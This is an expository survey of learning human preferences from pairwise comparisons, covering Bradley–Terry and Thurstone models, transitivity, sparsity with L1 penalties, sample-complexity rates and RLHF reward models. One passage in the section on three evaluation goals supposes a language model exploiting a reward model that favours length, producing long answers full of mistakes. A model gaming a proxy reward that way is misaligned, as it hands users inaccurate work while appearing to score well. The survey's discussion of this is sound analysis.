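# Learning human preferences from few comparisons, with and without built-in structure

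## The learning problem and the range of assumptions

Preference learning is a branch of statistics and machine learning that infers what people want from their choices. The data are usually pairwise comparisons, which record which of two options a person chose. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone analyzed such comparisons mathematically in 1927, and people who build sports ratings, search engines and recommender systems have long used them. Companies that train language models now also depend on them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer shows people pairs of answers, fits a "reward model" that predicts which answer they will choose, and then trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

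Learning from comparisons is attractive because people find it much easier to express a preference than to give calibrated scores (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026, *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*). But each comparison provides little information, and comparisons cost money. A learner that has only a few must also rely on assumptions about the form that preferences take. An assumption of this kind, made before seeing the data, is called a structural prior. A learner may assume a great deal (for example, that price and battery life alone decide which phone a person buys) or very little. The choice affects how many comparisons the learner needs and how wrong it can be.

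### What a comparison dataset contains, and why it is often small

*Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (Yao, He and Gastpar, 2025) represents each record as descriptions of the two options and a 0 or 1 that marks the winner. Each description is a list of numerical features, such as a phone's price and the quality of its camera. Records for language models contain the prompt, the answer that won and the answer that lost.

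Some datasets, such as PRISM, start from ratings, which researchers then turn into pairs. For PRISM, 1,500 people in 75 countries held 8,011 conversations with language models (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *PRISM-X*). Each person wrote an opening prompt, rated up to four replies on a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and continued with the model they had rated highest.

A comparison has two possible outcomes, so it provides at most one bit of information, and it provides a full bit only when both outcomes were equally likely beforehand. If a person picks A over B nine times in ten, each further answer to that question provides about 0.47 bits. Ranking 20 items means choosing one of 20! possible orders, which takes about 61 bits. Even a person who always answered consistently would have to answer at least 62 questions, and real people sometimes answer inconsistently.

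The price per answer varies widely. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) estimates that its human-checked pairs each cost $0.10 to $0.70 and took 10 seconds to 5 minutes. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports wages of $28 to $90 an hour, at which a five-minute comparison would cost $2.33 to $7.50 in pay alone. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) estimates that a whole project costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, or millions.

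It is easier to pay for more annotators than for more answers from each one. Zhang and colleagues count 27,172 comparisons in PRISM, but the median participant supplied 19. Their own dataset, Community Alignment, has 233,319 comparisons and a median of 67 per person. Such datasets therefore offer plenty of data for learning what people in general prefer, but a few dozen answers at best for learning what any one person prefers.

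Some of those answers will also be uninformative, because the two replies do not differ in the respect the person cares about. Zhang and colleagues sampled sets of four replies from each of 21 language models and found that, in 60 to 80 percent of cases, a set contained no reply that expressed traditional values or none that put economic and physical security first. A learner could not tell who holds those values from any number of comparisons among such replies.

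### Utility and random choice

A utility function gives each option a number, higher for options that a person prefers more. Machine learning researchers usually call it "reward". The economist Gérard Debreu proved in 1954 that such a function exists when preferences are complete, transitive and continuous. Completeness means that the person can rank any two options. Transitivity means that whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Continuity rules out sudden reversals when an option changes slightly.

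People are not perfectly consistent, as they would be if utility were fixed. A random utility model allows for this by making the better option more likely, but not certain, to be chosen. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (Makhijani and Ugander, 2018) defines an option's utility as a fixed quality plus random noise that varies from one occasion to the next. The person picks whichever option has the higher utility on that occasion. Different assumptions about the noise give different formulas for the probability of choosing A over B. In these formulas, d is the gap in fixed quality, u(A) − u(B).

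Noise with a Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve) gives the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

Normally distributed noise gives the Thurstone model, in which Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and s is the standard deviation of the difference between the two noise terms:

P(A over B) = Φ(d / s)

If A has utility 2 and B has utility 1, the gap is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and the Bradley–Terry chance of choosing A is 1/1.37, or 73 percent. The noise difference in the Bradley–Terry model has a standard deviation of about 1.81. With that value, the Thurstone formula gives Φ(0.55), or 71 percent. Because the results are so close, the choice of formula matters far less than the shared assumption that one number per option is enough.

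That assumption lets a learner predict choices it has never seen. If C has utility 0, the model gives B a 73 percent chance of being chosen over C. A, whose utility is 2 higher than C's, has an 88 percent chance against C. A learner that had seen only A compared with B and B compared with C could calculate that 88 percent.

### From a free probability to a sparse linear rule

The possible assumptions form a rough scale. The table shows how many numbers a learner must estimate under each one for 20 items with four features each.

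| Assumption | Free numbers for 20 items |
|---|---|
| A separate probability for every pair | 190 |
| Transitivity | 190, subject to an ordering |
| A utility for each item | 19 |
| Utility is a flexible function of features | up to 19 for these items |
| Utility is a sum of separate effects, one per feature | 16, if each feature has five levels |
| Utility is linear in the features | 4 |
| Utility is linear and only two features matter | 2, plus the choice of which two |

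Twenty items make 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs. A learner that gives each pair its own probability can represent any pattern of choice, including cycles in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. But as Makhijani and Ugander point out, it has no basis for predicting the choice within a pair that is missing from its data. A person who gives 19 answers, the PRISM median, can cover at most a tenth of the 190 pairs.

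Transitivity comes in several strengths. The weak form requires only that if A wins most of its comparisons with B, and B wins most of its comparisons with C, then A wins most of its comparisons with C. The strong form also constrains the sizes of the probabilities. If A ranks above B, then A's chance of beating any third item must be at least as high as B's. In *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons*, Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) prove that the weak form barely reduces the worst-case error compared with assuming nothing, whereas the strong form reduces it a great deal.

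Giving each item a utility is a further assumption, and a stronger one than it looks. The count falls to 19 because only the gaps between utilities matter. Adding the same constant to all 20 changes no prediction, so the learner can set one of them to zero. Shah and colleagues give an example, with four cars, of preferences that this assumption rules out. The cars run 20, 18, 12 and 6 kilometres on a litre of fuel, and their comfort falls in the same order. Buyers always choose the more economical car when the difference is at least 10 kilometres per litre, and otherwise they lean towards comfort. Car 2 always beats car 4, while car 1 beats car 3 seven times in eight, car 1 beats car 2 six times in eight, and car 3 beats car 4 five times in eight. These preferences satisfy strong transitivity, but no set of four utilities can produce them. Car 1 beats car 2 more often than car 3 beats car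 4, so the utility gap between cars 1 and 2 would have to be larger than the gap between cars 3 and 4. The gap between cars 1 and 3 would then be larger than the gap between cars 2 and 4, but car 1 beats car 3 less often than car 2 beats car 4.

A learner with 19 free utilities for 20 items cannot score a twenty-first until someone compares it with another item. A learner that computes utility from features can score the new item at once. If its function is flexible enough, as a large neural network is, it fits the original 20 items as freely as separate utilities would, provided that no two items share the same features. The learner's assumption is then about how utility extends from those items to the new one.

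An additive function rules out interactions between features, so a better camera adds the same amount to a phone's utility whether the phone is cheap or expensive. A linear function also requires each extra unit of a feature to add the same amount as the last. How restrictive linearity is depends on how the features were chosen. Yao and colleagues assume a linear reward, but for language models they take the features from a neural network with its last layer removed, and almost any pattern might be linear in those features.

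Sparsity is the assumption that only a few of many features affect the preference. It helps little when comparing phones with four features, but a lot when comparing texts with thousands. If five features out of 1,000 matter, the learner has to identify those five and estimate a weight for each. There are about eight trillion possible sets of five, so identifying the right one takes only about 43 bits of information.

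These assumptions cannot all be ordered from weakest to strongest. *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (2025) replaces transitivity with the assumption that a small number of underlying patterns approximately generate the whole table of pair probabilities. A learner can also assume less by seeking only a ranking. *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) ranks items by counting wins, with no condition on the pair probabilities, but a ranking does not give the chance that one item beats another. Allowing cycles also makes fitting computationally harder. Makhijani and Ugander prove that no parametric model that permits cycles can have a concave log-likelihood, the property that guarantees a fitting procedure will not get stuck on a suboptimal solution.

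### Hard restrictions and soft priors

A learner can impose any of these assumptions as a hard restriction or a soft prior. A hard restriction rules out some models entirely. For example, a learner limited to linear utilities cannot represent an interaction between price and camera quality, whatever the data show. A soft prior keeps every model available but gives some more weight than others.

One way to build a soft prior is the Bayesian method of assigning a probability to each possible model in advance, then updating those probabilities with the data. Another is to have the learner minimise its misfit to the data plus a penalty, such as one on large weights. The two methods are often equivalent. For example, *Softly Induced Functional Simplicity* (2026) notes that weight decay, a standard penalty in neural network training, acts as a Gaussian prior over the network's weights.

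Suppose that a person chooses A over B three times out of three. A Bradley–Terry learner with no prior fits these data best by pushing the utility gap towards infinity, and so predicts A with certainty. With a Gaussian prior on the gap, centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, the best-fitting gap is 0.88 and the predicted chance of A is 71 percent. The prior has less influence as data accumulate. After thirty choices of A out of thirty, the gap under the same prior is 2.43 and the predicted chance of A is 92 percent.

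Pretraining acts as an implicit soft prior. A language model trained on a large part of the internet already represents the difference between a polite answer and a rude one, so a reward model built on it only needs comparisons to learn which people prefer. Many systems combine soft and hard assumptions. In the personalised model that Kirk and colleagues trained on PRISM, one setting controls how far the model may drift from the language model it started as, which is a soft constraint. The model also represents every user as a weighted mix of a fixed set of shared vectors, which is a hard restriction because it cannot represent a user in any other way.

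In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) argues that hard restrictions are unnecessary and arguably undesirable. In his running example, he fits curves with a polynomial of degree 2, a polynomial of degree 15, and a polynomial of degree 15 with a penalty that grows with the power of each term. The penalised version uses the higher powers only when they are needed to fit the data. It did as well as or better than both of the others across three problems of different complexity and a range of sample sizes.

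The argument is persuasive, but the example favours the soft prior, because simple curves were good first guesses and so the penalty pointed in the right direction. Someone also has to choose the penalty's strength, and 19 answers from one person give little basis for that choice. A strong penalty that pulls in the wrong direction acts much like a hard restriction until there is a lot of data.

### Too little data or the wrong assumption

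A learner's prediction can be wrong because the learner has too few comparisons to estimate its parameters accurately, or because its assumptions rule out the true preferences. Statisticians call the first error variance and the second bias. The expected squared error of a prediction is the variance plus the square of the bias.

Suppose a person prefers A to B 70 percent of the time. One learner assumes nothing and uses the share of times the person chose A over B. This estimate is unbiased, so its expected squared error after n comparisons of that pair is its variance, 0.7 × 0.3 / n = 0.21/n. A second learner relies on a slightly false theory that predicts 60 percent. If we assume for simplicity that it has no variance, its squared error is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 regardless of n. The two errors are equal at n = 21, and the second learner predicts better on average only when there are fewer comparisons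 than that.

The assumption-free learner needs 21 comparisons for every pair of items. Twenty items form 190 pairs, so the total is 21 × 190 = 3,990 comparisons, roughly sixty times what the median annotator in Community Alignment supplied. The basic case for built-in structure is that, with so few comparisons available from one person, an assumption can be worth making even if it is visibly wrong.

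*A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) states the same lesson in general terms: the smaller the training sample and the harder the problem, the stronger the built-in bias a model needs. *A Falsificationist Account of Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) describes two opposite failures. A rigid class of rules fits even its training data poorly (underfitting), while a very flexible class fits the noise along with the pattern (overfitting). These principles don't specify which structure to build in. A false assumption that puts the figure at 40 percent instead of 60 has a squared error of 0.09, and the assumption-free learner overtakes it after three comparisons.

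### Why "unconstrained" is relative

Neural reward models trained in the standard way assume a particular structure in preferences, although researchers often present them as assuming nothing. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) describes the usual method, in which a neural network scores each answer and the logistic function turns the difference between two scores into a probability. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a network in place of the list of utilities. However large the network, it cannot represent a cycle among three answers to the same prompt, or the four-car pattern above. The eight reward models of Liu and colleagues, which range from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, all use only the Bradley–Terry objective.

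Whether this does harm depends on the data. Pukdee and colleagues show that the formula is exact when the processes that supply winning and losing answers are independent of each other. Otherwise, training settles on the Bradley–Terry model closest to the observed choices.

A second assumption, often left implicit, is that everyone who supplied comparisons shares one utility function. Training a single reward model on all their comparisons makes this assumption and treats any disagreement between them as noise. Some datasets leave no alternative. The HH dataset of 169,352 comparisons, which Zhang and colleagues compare with their own, does not separate the answers of its 115 annotators, so nobody can use it to fit a model of each. An "unconstrained" learner therefore assumes little about how utility depends on the features, but it may still assume a good deal about other things, including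 whether people share the same utility function.

### Three goals that can come apart

Researchers judge preference learners by different standards. The most common test is to hold back some of the comparisons and see how well the learner predicts them. A harder test is transfer, in which the questions or people come from a different source than the training data. The most demanding goal is to recover the reward function itself. This matters most when another system will maximise that function, since the search for high scores may lead to options unlike any that people compared.

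A small example shows how the three differ. Suppose that in every training pair the longer answer is also the more accurate one, by the same margin. A learner that puts all its weight on length will predict held-back comparisons as well as one that puts all its weight on accuracy. But the two will score a long answer full of mistakes very differently, and a language model trained to maximize the first learner's score would write many such answers.

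The choice of error measure can hide this. Yao and colleagues average the difference between the estimated and true rewards over the pairs in the dataset. Both learners in the example above would have the same error on that measure, even though it resembles the third goal. Shah and colleagues measure error in the pair probabilities, which is closer to the first goal. The gap between goals also appears in practice. Liu and colleagues compared 31 open reward models and found that an increase from about 80 to above 90 on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, did not reliably bring higher scores on seven newer tests.

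### Kinds of evidence

Theorems can show how many comparisons a learner needs under stated conditions and prove that no method does better, but they cannot show that people meet those conditions. Simulations replace the person with a program whose reward function the researcher wrote, so they are the only setting where researchers can check directly whether a learner recovered the true reward. But the simulated person usually chooses by a formula like Bradley–Terry, which favors learners that assume the same formula.

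Experiments on human choice test the assumptions directly, but mostly with simple options such as gambles, for which researchers can collect many answers under controlled conditions. Tests on new questions or new groups of people measure transfer. Studies of reward models for language models are closest to commercial use, but their results also depend on the pretrained network, the curated dataset and the training recipe, so it is hard to attribute a result to any one assumption.

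Fewer studies test a system with the people whose preferences it is supposed to have learned. Kirk and colleagues brought back 530 PRISM participants two years after the original study and had each of them talk to four models without knowing which was which. Three of the topics came from the first study and one, emotional wellbeing, was new. The team then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. The simulated users ranked the models in roughly the same overall order as the real ones, but on individual judgements they agreed with the real users far less than people agree with themselves. Simulated users may therefore be good enough to show which method does best on average, but doing well with them is weak evidence that a method has learned what one person wants.

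## Theory: how many comparisons each assumption saves

Sorting 1,000 items takes at least about 8,530 comparisons even if every answer is correct, since that is the base-2 logarithm of 1000!, the number of possible orders. Standard sorting methods come close to this minimum. A learner can use far fewer comparisons only if it rules out most orders in advance.

Giving each item its own utility doesn't rule out any ordering, since utilities can put the items in any order. Kadıoğlu, Tian and colleagues (2021), in *On the Sample Complexity of Rank Regression from Pairwise Comparisons*, review results in which learning a separate score for each of N items takes on the order of N log N comparisons, ignoring a constant multiplier. The number of comparisons needed to sort N items grows at the same rate. To use fewer comparisons, a learner has to relate the utilities to information it already has about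 the items.

### Items at known positions

*Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (Jamieson and Nowak, 2011) assumes that each item has a known position in d-dimensional space, and that a person ranks the items by their distance from an ideal point unknown to the learner. For wines described by sweetness and acidity, d is 2 and the ideal point is the person's favourite combination. Jamieson and Nowak compare the task to an eye test. An optician can find a good prescription among millions with a handful of "better or worse?" questions, because the optician knows how the prescriptions relate to one another.

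If we draw a line midway between two wines on the map, at right angles to the segment joining them, it separates the points closer to the first wine from those closer to the second. The person's choice between the wines therefore shows which side of the line their ideal point is on. In more than two dimensions, a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent replaces the line.

Three wines give three such lines, which divide the map into six regions, one for each order of the three wines. Four wines give six lines but only 18 regions, so six of the 24 orders cannot occur, wherever the ideal point is. As items are added, the orders that can occur become a tiny fraction of the total. Their number is roughly N^(2d) / (2^d × d!), which is about 125 billion for 1,000 wines in two dimensions, whereas the total, 1000!, has 2,568 digits. The base-2 logarithm of 125 billion is about 37, so the minimum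 falls from 8,530 comparisons to 37.

Jamieson and Nowak's algorithm gets close to this minimum by choosing each question based on the earlier answers. It adds the items one at a time in random order. Before asking about a new wine and an earlier one, it checks whether the dividing line between them crosses the region where the ideal point must lie. If it doesn't, the earlier answers determine which wine is preferred, and the algorithm skips the question. Once the algorithm has ranked k items, the region is so small that the chance of a crossing is on the order of d/k². The next item could be compared with any of those k items, so it needs on the order of d/k questions. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N grows like log N, so the total is on the order of d log N.

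In simulations with 100 items and between 1 and 100 dimensions, the algorithm never used more than twice the minimum number of questions. At that ratio, 1,000 wines in two dimensions would take at most 74 questions. But the result is an average and assumes that all possible orders are equally likely. Some regions can border on as many as N − 1 lines, and a person whose ideal point is in one of them may have to answer 999 questions about the 1,000 wines.

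Choosing pairs at random takes many more comparisons. The learner can be sure of the exact order only after asking about every pair whose line forms part of the region's border, and in two dimensions there are at least two such pairs. The chance that a random sample includes two particular pairs is about the square of the share of pairs sampled. For an even chance of including both, the learner would need to sample 71 percent of the 499,500 pairs, or about 353,000 comparisons, which is far more than sorting takes without a map.

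This comparison depends heavily on the demand for an exact order. Jamieson and Nowak also prove that if a learner correctly ranks m randomly chosen items, any order that fits both this ranking and the map will get only a fraction of all pairs wrong, on the order of d/m². For 50 randomly chosen wines on a two-dimensional map, that fraction is on the order of 2/50², or 0.08 percent. Comparing those wines with one another takes 1,225 questions, all of which the learner could fix in advance. A learner that can tolerate a few mistakes therefore keeps much of the saving without choosing its questions adaptively. Still, *Approximate Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (2018) notes that, for ranking in general, adaptive choice typically needs fewer comparisons.

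People also make errors. If errors are independent each time a question is asked, the learner can repeat the question and take the majority answer. This raises the total to the order of d log²N / (1 − 2p)² comparisons, where p is the chance of a wrong answer. Dividing by (1 − 2p)² multiplies the number of comparisons by about 6 when p is 30 percent and by 100 when p is 45 percent. But one person may give the same wrong answer every time. For that case, Jamieson and Nowak's algorithm compares items A and B with other items that may lie between them. If the person prefers A to some item C, and C to B, that counts as a vote for A over B.

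Jamieson and Nowak tried this method on human judgements of how similar 100 audio signals were to one another, taking each signal in turn as the ideal point. On a two-dimensional map, the algorithm requested comparisons for 14.5 percent of the pairs, or roughly 700, and its order disagreed with the judgements on 31 percent of pairs. The order implied by the map itself disagreed on 23 percent. Sorting 100 items without the map would take only 525 comparisons if nobody made mistakes, so the extra comparisons needed to handle errors outnumbered those the method saved. Jamieson and Nowak also built the map from the full set of similarity judgements, and in a new application somebody would have to build a map before the algorithm could save any comparisons.

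### Noisy choices and linear utility

Yao and colleagues study a learner that knows each option's features and assumes that utility is linear in them. If θ is the list of d weights and x the list of an option's features, the reward is

r(x) = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θ_d x_d

and the chance of choosing A over B is F((r(A) − r(B)) / σ). The number σ sets how random the choices are, and F is an S-shaped function such as the logistic, which gives the Bradley–Terry model. To measure error, Yao and colleagues take the true and estimated reward gaps for each pair in the dataset, square the difference between them, and average the squares.

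With no further assumptions, the smallest worst-case error that any method can guarantee is on the order of d/n, where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons. Statisticians call this the minimax rate. Each feature has one weight, and estimating it adds an error of about 1/n, so twice as many features require twice as many comparisons for the same accuracy. The rate does not depend on the number of items.

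This rate applies when the pairs are fixed and only the answers are random. Kadıoğlu and colleagues treat the items as random too, and try to recover the weights themselves, up to a common multiplier. Their method subtracts the loser's features from the winner's in each comparison, averages these differences, and rescales the result to allow for correlations between features. Winners tend to have more of what the person values, so the average points in the direction of the true weights.

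The proof is difficult because one item can appear in many pairs. An unusual item affects all of its comparisons, so they are not independent and the standard theorems about averages do not apply. Kadıoğlu and colleagues point out that two earlier analyses of the problem hold only if each item appears in a single pair. Their guarantee allows reuse but assumes normally distributed features. Ignoring logarithmic factors, it requires on the order of d/ε² items and dN/ε² comparisons to get within ε of the right answer.

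That is N times as many comparisons as the d/n rate would imply for the same accuracy. But Kadıoğlu and colleagues prove only that this number is enough, not that it is necessary, so some of the gap may come from the method of proof.

### When only a few features matter

Yao and colleagues show that the minimax rate falls from d/n to k log(d/k)/n if only k of the d weights are nonzero. With 1,000 features, of which 10 matter, k log(d/k) is 10 × 4.6, or about 46, compared with 1,000 for d. Ignoring constants, the sparsity assumption therefore reduces the number of comparisons needed by a factor of about 22.

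The proof that no method can do better starts from a large collection of weight lists, each with k nonzero entries. The lists differ substantially but lead to such similar choices that n comparisons cannot reliably distinguish them. The logarithm of the number of lists is on the order of k log(d/k), which is why this term appears in the rate. A learner needs extra comparisons to find out which features matter, but their number grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate features.

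One method that achieves this rate fits the weights for every possible set of k features and keeps the best fit. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose 10 features out of 1,000, so a computer that fitted a billion sets per second would need more than eight million years.

The practical alternative is an L1 penalty, which equals β times the sum of the absolute values of the weights. A feature that does not improve the fit enough to offset the penalty gets a weight of exactly zero. A computer can solve the resulting optimization problem efficiently, and the learner does not need to know k. Yao and colleagues prove two rates for this method, a slow one that holds generally and a fast one that requires a condition on the data. The table shows how many comparisons each formula implies for d = 1,000 and k = 10, with all constants set to 1.

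| Method | Order of error | Comparisons for an error of 0.1 | Comparisons for an error of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sparsity | d/n | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Search of every set of 10 features | k log(d/k)/n | 460 | 4,600 |
| L1 penalty, fast rate | k log(d)/n | 690 | 6,900 |
| L1 penalty, slow rate | √(k log(d)/n) | 6,900 | 690,000 |

The fast rate requires only about 50 percent more comparisons than the infeasible search. The slow rate is much less useful because, for an error of 0.01, its guarantee is weaker than that of a learner that ignores sparsity. The L1 method may still do better in practice than its guarantee.

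The fast rate requires a restricted eigenvalue condition. Roughly, the comparisons must make it possible to separate the effect of any small group of features from the effects of the others. A dataset that lists prices in both euros and dollars would violate the condition, and so would the earlier example in which longer answers are always more accurate by the same margin. When the condition holds, the theorem bounds the error in the weights as well as the error in the reward gaps.

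### Tests of the L1 penalty

Yao and colleagues first tested the penalty on simulated people. Each person had 100 weights, most of them zero, and chose between random options by the Bradley–Terry formula. Over 20 repetitions, the L1 method had a smaller error than ordinary maximum likelihood, which picks the weights that make the observed choices most probable. Its advantage grew as the share of relevant features fell, and was especially large with few comparisons. The best penalty strength fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, consistent with the theorems. These results support the theorems, but the simulated people were designed to have sparse preferences.

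The tests on language models used real people's choices. One dataset, rm-static, has 76,300 pairs of machine-written replies, and the other, SHP, contains human-written text. Yao and colleagues turned three small language models into reward models by replacing the last layer with one that outputs a single score, and applied the L1 penalty to that layer's weights.

When they trained the whole network, the penalty raised test accuracy by 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points. On rm-static, the smallest model (Pythia-70M) went from 60.5 to 61.8 percent and the largest (Llama-3.2-3B) from 68.4 to 69.4. On SHP, Pythia-70M went from 60.8 to 62.1 percent and Llama-3.2-3B from 66.5 to 67.3.

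These gains are probably somewhat inflated. Yao and colleagues tried 13 penalty strengths and reported the one with the highest average accuracy, while the model without a penalty had only one setting. Picking the best of 13 noisy results makes a method look better than it is. But they also report that the penalised models beat the baseline over a wide range of strengths, which is unlikely to be due to luck alone.

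In a second test, closer to the theory, they froze all of Llama-3.2-1B except the new last layer, so the learner had to estimate one weight for each of 2,048 fixed features. They set the penalty to β = 0.5/√n without tuning it. Accuracy improved by at least 3 percent, and the penalised model did better at every sample size on both datasets. This is stronger evidence that the penalty helps when comparisons are scarce.

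It is weaker evidence that people's preferences are sparse. On rm-static, the learner used 92 features (about 4.5 percent) after 800 comparisons and 154 (about 7.5 percent) after 3,200. If a fixed set of 92 features determined people's choices, the number should have levelled off. Some of the increase may come from the formula for the penalty, which halves it when the data quadruple. Yao and colleagues also compared the L1 penalty only with no penalty, so a penalty that shrinks all the weights without setting any to zero might have helped as much.

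### Transitivity without utility

Shah and colleagues give a reason for a learner to assume less than the results so far might suggest. They drop utility and keep only strong transitivity, under which a higher-ranked item is at least as likely as a lower-ranked one to beat any third item. The learner sees one comparison of each pair among N items and estimates all the pair probabilities. Its error is the average squared error of those estimates.

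A learner that assumes nothing has the equivalent of one coin toss per pair to learn from, so adding items does not reduce its error. If the Bradley–Terry model is true, fitting it gives an error on the order of 1/N. Under strong transitivity alone, the best possible error is between the order of 1/N and the order of log²N/N. Assuming only transitivity therefore increases the error by at most a logarithmic factor, and it allows many patterns of choice that no set of utilities can produce, such as the four-car example.

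This is possible because the data contain about N²/2 answers, while identifying the order of N items takes only on the order of N log N bits. When the table is sorted by that order, the probabilities only rise or only fall along each row and column, so a learner that knows the order can pool the answers from neighbouring pairs. The 1/N rate is also consistent with the d/n rate above, because one utility per item and about N²/2 comparisons give a ratio of parameters to comparisons of about 2/N.

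Moderate transitivity, which lies between the weak and strong forms, requires A's chance of beating C to be at least the lower of A's chance of beating B and B's chance of beating C. Shah and colleagues prove that this assumption, like the weak form, saves almost no comparisons.

The main drawback of giving up utility is the added computation. The best-performing estimator must search all N! orders for the best fit, and Shah and colleagues suspect that no fast algorithm can do this. A fast alternative, singular value thresholding, breaks the table of wins and losses into simple patterns and shrinks or removes those too faint to distinguish from noise. Its worst-case error is on the order of 1/√N, and Shah and colleagues prove that a better analysis could not lower this figure.

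Later work has narrowed the gap. *Breaking the 1/√n Barrier* (2018) introduced a fast algorithm with error of order N^(−3/4). In *Statistical and computational challenges in ranking* (2025), Carpentier and Verzelen credit Liu and Moitra with further reducing the error to about N^(−5/6) by pooling information across many items instead of comparing them two at a time. *Optimal rates for ranking a permuted isotonic matrix in polynomial time* (2023) extended this rate to datasets with missing comparisons.

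| Method | Order of error | Value for 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry fit, if the model is true | 1/N | 0.001 |
| Best method under strong transitivity | 1/N to log²N/N | 0.001 to 0.048 |
| Singular value thresholding | N^(−1/2) | 0.032 |
| *Breaking the 1/√n Barrier* | N^(−3/4) | 0.006 |
| Best fast algorithms known | N^(−5/6) | 0.003 |

The last column ignores constants, and its last two rows also ignore logarithmic factors. These factors matter at realistic sizes. For 1,000 items, log²N is about 48 and √N is about 32, so the upper bound for the ideal estimator is worse than the bound for singular value thresholding. It becomes better only above about 5,500 items. The claim that assuming only transitivity requires few extra comparisons therefore applies only when N is large.

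Carpentier and Verzelen report that it is still unknown whether a fast algorithm can match the ideal one under strong transitivity. Researchers have closed the gap between fast and ideal algorithms for a looser model, in which experts have a consistent order of ability but the questions have no order of difficulty. *Optimal level set estimation for non-parametric tournament and crowdsourcing problems* (2024) shows that any remaining gap can arise only when the pair probabilities take many different values.

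An algorithm that needs few comparisons in theory can also take too long to run. Shah and colleagues describe one whose error falls at nearly the ideal rate whenever every pair has a clear favourite, but they left it out of their simulations because its running time grows too steeply with the number of items. In one simulation, where the higher-ranked item won each comparison with probability 0.9, the error of a fitted Thurstone model stopped falling as they added items, while the error of singular value thresholding continued to fall.

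### Constants, features and true structure

The constants can be large. For the exhaustive search over feature sets, Yao and colleagues state the multiplier explicitly. If choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with σ = 1, and neither the list of weights nor the difference between two options is longer than 1, the multiplier is about 1,280. With 10 relevant features out of 1,000, the guaranteed error is then about 59,000/n. Ignoring the data and setting every weight to zero would give an error of at most 1, so the theorem guarantees an improvement only after about 59,000 comparisons.

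The number of comparisons needed in practice is probably far lower, since the L1 penalty helped with 800 comparisons and 2,048 features. The rates are a guide to how that number grows with d and k, but not to how many comparisons to buy.

The fast rate for the L1 penalty has another problem of this kind. Its condition requires the two options in a pair to differ on every feature, by an average squared difference of at least one half, so with 1,000 features some pairs must be at least 22 units apart. But the analysis treats the largest distance between options as fixed regardless of the number of features. Unless the weights shrink to compensate, the multiplier in front of the fast rate grows very steeply as features are added.

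The theorems also take the features as given. Llama-3.2-1B had learned its 2,048 features from a large amount of text before Yao and colleagues collected any comparisons, and their count of comparisons doesn't account for that training. When a network learns its features from the comparisons themselves, it is unclear what number to use for d. Kadıoğlu and colleagues cite a study in which Yıldız and colleagues trained a network with 5.9 million parameters on comparisons among 80 images. Eighty images form only 3,160 pairs, but the network scored 0.92 on new images, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If d were the number of parameters, the d/n rate would offer no useful guarantee for such a network.

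The rates hold only if the assumed structure is true. If a person's choices depend on eleven features and the learner can use only ten, k log(d/k)/n still shrinks towards zero as the number of comparisons n grows, but the bias from omitting the eleventh feature generally remains.

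## Theory: what is learned when the assumption is false

When an assumption is false, a learner given unlimited comparisons converges to the model in its class that best fits the choices. The remaining bias depends on that model, which may predict well or badly.

A cycle is the simplest example. Suppose a person chooses A over B 80 percent of the time, B over C 80 percent of the time, and C over A 80 percent of the time, and a learner sees each pair equally often. Each option usually beats one rival and loses to the other, so a Bradley–Terry learner gives all three the same utility and predicts 50 percent for every pair. Its log loss (the average of −ln q, where q is the probability it assigned to the person's choice) is 0.693. A learner with a separate probability for each pair would reach 0.500, the lowest value possible when choices are this random. More comparisons would not shrink this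 gap of 0.193.

### The closest Bradley–Terry model

Pukdee and colleagues work out what Bradley–Terry training recovers by starting from the data, without supposing that a utility function exists. Let P(x, y, y′) be the share of records in which answer y beat answer y′ for prompt x. The "conditional preference distribution" is the chance that y wins, given that somebody compared the two:

ω(y over y′ | x) = P(x, y, y′) / (P(x, y, y′) + P(x, y′, y))

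If y beat y′ in 3 percent of the records and lost to it in 1 percent, ω is 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75. Every comparison dataset has such a distribution, even one with many cycles.

A Bradley–Terry model can match the distribution exactly only if each answer y has a positive number h(y) such that the odds of y beating y′ equal h(y)/h(y′). For three answers, the odds of A over B, B over C and C over A must then multiply to 1, because every h cancels. In the cycle, each of these odds is 4, so the product is 64.

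If winning and losing answers are generated independently, a Bradley–Terry model fits the preference probabilities. Pukdee and colleagues also prove a converse, that whenever a Bradley–Terry model fits, some pair of independent processes could have produced the same probabilities. With independent processes, an answer's score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its frequency among winners to its frequency among losers. An answer that makes up 6 percent of winners and 2 percent of losers scores ln 3, or about 1.10. Independence fails when, for example, a developer produces each winning answer by editing the losing one.

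When no exact match exists, the closest model is the one with the smallest average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and predicted probabilities. This divergence is the extra log loss from using the wrong probabilities, such as the 0.193 in the cycle. The average weights each pair by how often it appears in the data, so the closest model depends on which pairs the developer chose to collect. Suppose the data are unlimited, but 80 percent of the comparisons in the cycle are between A and B, and each of the other pairs supplies 10 percent. The best fit then ranks A first, C second and B last. It predicts that A beats C 63 percent of the time, although the person chooses C 80 percent of the time. If B and C are the common pair instead, the best fit for the same person ranks B first, A second and C last.

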